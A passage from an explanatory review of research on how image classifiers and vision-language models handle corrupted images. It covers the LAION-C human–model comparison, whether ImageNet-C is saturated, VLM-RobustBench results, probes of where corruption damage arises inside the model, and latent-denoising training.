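| None (clean photographs) | 99.8 | 99.2 |

Most of the errors before this training were therefore avoidable. At the strongest level of vertical lines, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The gains for shapes and stickers are less certain, because the paper's figures for individual levels do not match the averages in the table.

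At the strongest level, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks succeed on such images by using what remains of the background. For example, a patch of water makes "boat" or "fish" more likely even when the boat or fish is completely hidden.

### People and models on LAION-C

Nineteen students classified 600 images each, giving 11,400 answers in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, and then had two seconds to click on a category. They earned a bonus for each block of 60 images in which they got more than 90% right. The warm-up used different distortions from the test so that students couldn't practise on the test distortions.

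The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-02 and EVA giant are vision transformers that trained partly by filling in hidden patches of images.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | ResNet-50 | EVA-02 | EVA giant | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 28.0 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
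| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 20.8 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 65.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 23.4 | 93.6 | 97.2 | 80.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 21.2 | 76.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 7.0 | 40.6 | 53.4 | 36.5 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 19.9 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 54.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The models win by a wide margin on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers corruptions. On the other three corruptions, the best models and the best people are within five points, though people beat every model on vertical lines at the highest strength. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, a little below GPT-4o but above the average person.

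The "best person" differs from row to row. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so each row gives the best score among about six people, measured on 300 images. Chance alone could move such a score by three points, about the size of EVA-02's lead on vertical lines. The wide margins are far too large to be explained by this chance variation.

Models and people also made their mistakes on different images. Error consistency, which is zero when two classifiers agree no more than chance predicts, ranged from near zero to a little over 0.4. That is about the same range as in the 2021 comparison, even though the newer models are much more accurate. No two people classified the same image, so the experiment could not measure how consistent people are with one another.

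The newer models' strength on stickers may come from practice at a similar task. Apart from GPT-4o and Gemini, the four networks with the highest scores on stickers (34.6% to 53.4%) were all trained to fill in hidden patches, and no other classifier in the published results passed 25%. Stickers also hide small square patches, so the test resembles the training task even if no training image had stickers on it. The benefit is narrow, since two of those four networks, both versions of BEiT v2, got only about 12% right on geometric shapes, where ViT-H got 64%.

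More web data does not guarantee a better score. A ViT-B trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, averaged 47.1%, while one pretrained on two billion LAION images averaged 36.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the ImageNet-21k model divides each image into smaller patches.

### Whether ImageNet-C is saturated

Li and colleagues describe scores on ImageNet-C as saturating, meaning that the best models do so well that the test no longer separates them. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a table in which CLIP averages only 25.7% on ImageNet-C, which seems to contradict this.

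The scores come from very different tests. Most of Li and colleagues' web-scale models were trained further on ImageNet's labels after learning from the web, whereas Huang and colleagues used CLIP *zero-shot*, giving it only the names of the classes. Li and colleagues observed the levelling-off on 16 broad categories, while the standard test has 1,000 classes. Confusing two breeds of dog counts as an error only with 1,000 classes, which makes a large difference to the scores. On clean photographs, ViT-H scores 88.6% with 1,000 classes and 99.8% with 16.

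Severity probably differs too. Li and colleagues used all five levels. Huang and colleagues do not state which levels they used, but Kang and Guo measured 24.5% for CLIP at severity 5, so the 25.7% probably also comes from severity 5. A low zero-shot score on the strongest corruptions is compatible with high scores for larger, fine-tuned models on easier versions of the test.

Even so, "saturated" is too strong a word for ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues report that their models' average accuracy on it stays near or above 60% as severity rises, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. They also compared LAION-C with the 1,000-class ImageNet-C, using 40 models that each scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C. Because of this cutoff, the comparison cannot show that web-scale models in general do well on ImageNet-C. The two benchmarks' rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.66. If there were no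 ties, the benchmarks ordered 83% of model pairs the same way.

The 2026 results for individual corruptions also help test the argument about exposure. The version of CLIP that Huang and colleagues use by default has a clean accuracy of 66.7%.

| Corruption | Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 55.0 |
| Fog | 37.0 |
| JPEG compression | 33.5 |
| Defocus blur | 24.1 |
| Contrast | 17.6 |
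| Glass blur | 15.8 |
| Elastic transformation | 13.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.0 |

Training on web images surely exposes a model to JPEG compression, but strong compression still halves CLIP's accuracy. Exposure to a corruption in training is therefore not enough to make a model robust to its strongest forms, perhaps because most web images are only mildly compressed. A corruption can be difficult for a model even if it is too common in the training data to test generalisation to unseen corruptions. ImageNet-C is still a reasonable test of whether a web-scale model can classify noisy or blurred images reliably, but a high score is no longer evidence that the model generalised to these corruptions rather than learning them from its training data.

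Huang and colleagues also tried to recover the lost accuracy. Their method keeps a running average of the image vectors that CLIP assigns to each class, weighted toward confident predictions, and classifies new images partly by their similarity to these averages. This adjusts the readout without changing the image encoder, and it raised accuracy from 25.7% to 26.3%. CAMA, which adjusts normalization layers inside the network, gained about ten points on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The set-ups differ, since Huang's method handles one image at a time, but the contrast suggests that much of the damage happens inside CLIP's encoder, where a small change to the readout cannot repair it.

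### Models that answer questions about images

Many web-scale models now produce text instead of choosing a class. In a *vision-language model* of this kind, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projection converts these into the form a language model accepts, and the language model generates an answer from them and a question.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with open weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 42 alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, which mostly covers what is in the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-level questions with ten options. To keep the work manageable, they used a fifth of each set (869 and 532 questions, respectively). The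 main results cover nine models that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

A language model can sometimes answer a question without looking. Saxena and colleagues therefore also removed the images, and defined *visual gain* as accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. The average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Dividing the accuracy lost to a corruption by the visual gain gives the share of the image's benefit that the corruption removes:

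(clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

If a model scores 88% with clean images, 40% without images and 76% with blurred images, clean images add 48 points and blur removes 12 of them, or a quarter of the benefit. A corruption that removes more than 100% of the benefit leaves the model doing worse than it would with no image.

This ratio is unstable when the visual gain is small. The smallest Qwen model averaged −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, where a negative value means that accuracy rose under corruption. Because its visual gain was only 7.1 points, that rise was half a point, or about three questions in 532.

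### The most and least harmful alterations

Most alterations did little damage. On MMBench, the average setting removed between 3.5% and 7.7% of the image's benefit, depending on the model. The largest losses came from a few alterations that resample or distort the picture. The strongest "upsample" setting removed 66% of the benefit on MMBench and lowered one model's accuracy by 34 points. The strongest elastic transformation removed 54%, and the strongest zoom blur removed 25%.

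The next table shows the average fall in accuracy, in points, for some of the milder or simpler alterations.

| Alteration | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down image | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, mildest setting | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 | −0.2 |

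Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by only 1.6 points, far less than the mildest glass blur did. Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged a picture looks is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model, and that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile".

Flips and inverted colours are doubtful evidence for this. Unlike fog or blur, mirroring a picture changes the answer to "Which cup is on the left?", and inverting its colours changes the answer to "What colour is the car?" The benchmark compares every answer with the original one, so a model that answers such a question correctly for the altered picture is marked wrong. This could also help explain why inverted colours did much less harm on MMMU-Pro.

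The glass blur result is also odd because, on both question sets, the mildest setting did the most harm and the strongest did the least. Some feature of the models might cause this, or the three settings might not blur the images in the intended order of severity.

The results for elastic transformation and zoom blur do not have these problems. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the models are vulnerable because their vision encoders divide the image into square patches, and distortion changes what each patch contains. They did not test this explanation, and earlier results make it doubtful. ResNet-50 has no such patches, yet elastic transformation and glass blur were also among the corruptions that reduced its accuracy the most relative to AlexNet. Disrupting the positions of fine detail seems to lower accuracy in networks of both designs.

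The models' tolerance of noise and low resolution varied by family. Strong shot noise lowered accuracy by 12.9 points for Gemma but only 5.1 for the Qwen models. Strong pixelation lowered it by 13.0 points for the InternVL models and 6.1 for the Qwen models. Model size mattered less, and 3.8% of settings lowered accuracy by more than a tenth for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model.

Saxena and colleagues also computed a mean corruption error (mCE), using Gemma instead of AlexNet as the baseline. On MMBench, mCE adds little information beyond each model's clean error.

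| Model | Clean error (%) | Clean error as a share of Gemma's (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 9.3 | 63 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.8 | 67 | 70.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 10.9 | 74 | 81.2 |
| Molmo2-8B | 11.6 | 79 | 78.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 13.4 | 91 | 92.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7 | 100 | 100.0 |

For most of these models, the mCE is within a few points of what clean accuracy alone would predict. The Qwen models rank first mainly because they answer more questions correctly on clean images. The clearest exception is InternVL3.5-8B, which does worse on corrupted images than its clean accuracy suggests.

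### From the vision encoder to the answer

A wrong answer to a question about a blurred picture could come from the model's vision encoder, its projection or its language model. To find out which, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025, *Response Wide Shut?*) trained linear probes to name the main object from the output of each part. They also recorded the object that the model named in its written answer. They used photographs of everyday objects from Pascal VOC, corrupted with four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow. They chose these corruptions because such models handle many others well.

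The table shows how many points of accuracy the corruptions cost at each stage.

| Model | Vision encoder | Projection | Language model (probe) | Written answer | Written answers correct on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 38.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 70.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 90.2 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 94.1 |

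Corruption reduces accuracy least at the written-answer stage, but Chandhok and colleagues warn that this apparent robustness is largely misleading. If the language model makes poor use of the visual information, damage to that information has little effect on the answer. In the most extreme case, BLIP-2, a probe on the encoder names 98% of objects correctly but the model itself names only 38%, and corruption changes neither figure much. Models that answered more accurately on clean images lost more accuracy under corruption.

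Most of the measurable loss is already present in the encoder's output. The projection adds at most 0.8 points, and it adds as much in BLIP-2 as in LLaVA-NEXT. These results give little support to Chandhok and colleagues' claim that the projection is also to blame, especially in the two LLaVA models, whose projections are simpler than those of the BLIP models.

Each probe reads the average of the vectors for all parts of the image, while the language model receives the vectors separately. If snow hides part of a dog, the language model could still use the undamaged parts, whereas the average mixes them with the damaged ones. The probes may therefore underestimate how much usable information the encoder's output contains.

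### Training with noise inside the model

A training method from 2026 disturbs the image vectors directly. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, note that vision-language models usually learn only from whether their text is right, which trains their internal picture of the image only indirectly. During training, they replace some of the projected vectors with a blank marker and mix noise into others:

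(1 − τ)·z + τ·ε

Here z is the original vector, ε is random noise and τ is the strength, drawn separately for each vector. A small added network must then recover the vision encoder's clean features from a middle layer of the language model. The researchers apply noise mainly to the most important parts of the picture and blanks mainly to the less important ones, because an important part would be too hard to recover from a blank. They remove the added network after training, so the model runs at its usual speed.

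They tested the method on three open models, using questions whose images had noise, blur, weather effects or digital corruption, and report higher accuracy and a smaller decline at both moderate and severe strengths. The improvement is notable because the training noise is independent from one vector to the next, while fog or blur changes all the vectors together. The model may have learned to fill in a damaged part of the picture from the parts around it. But learning to recover clean features is also extra visual training, which could make the model more accurate on corrupted images even without the training noise.
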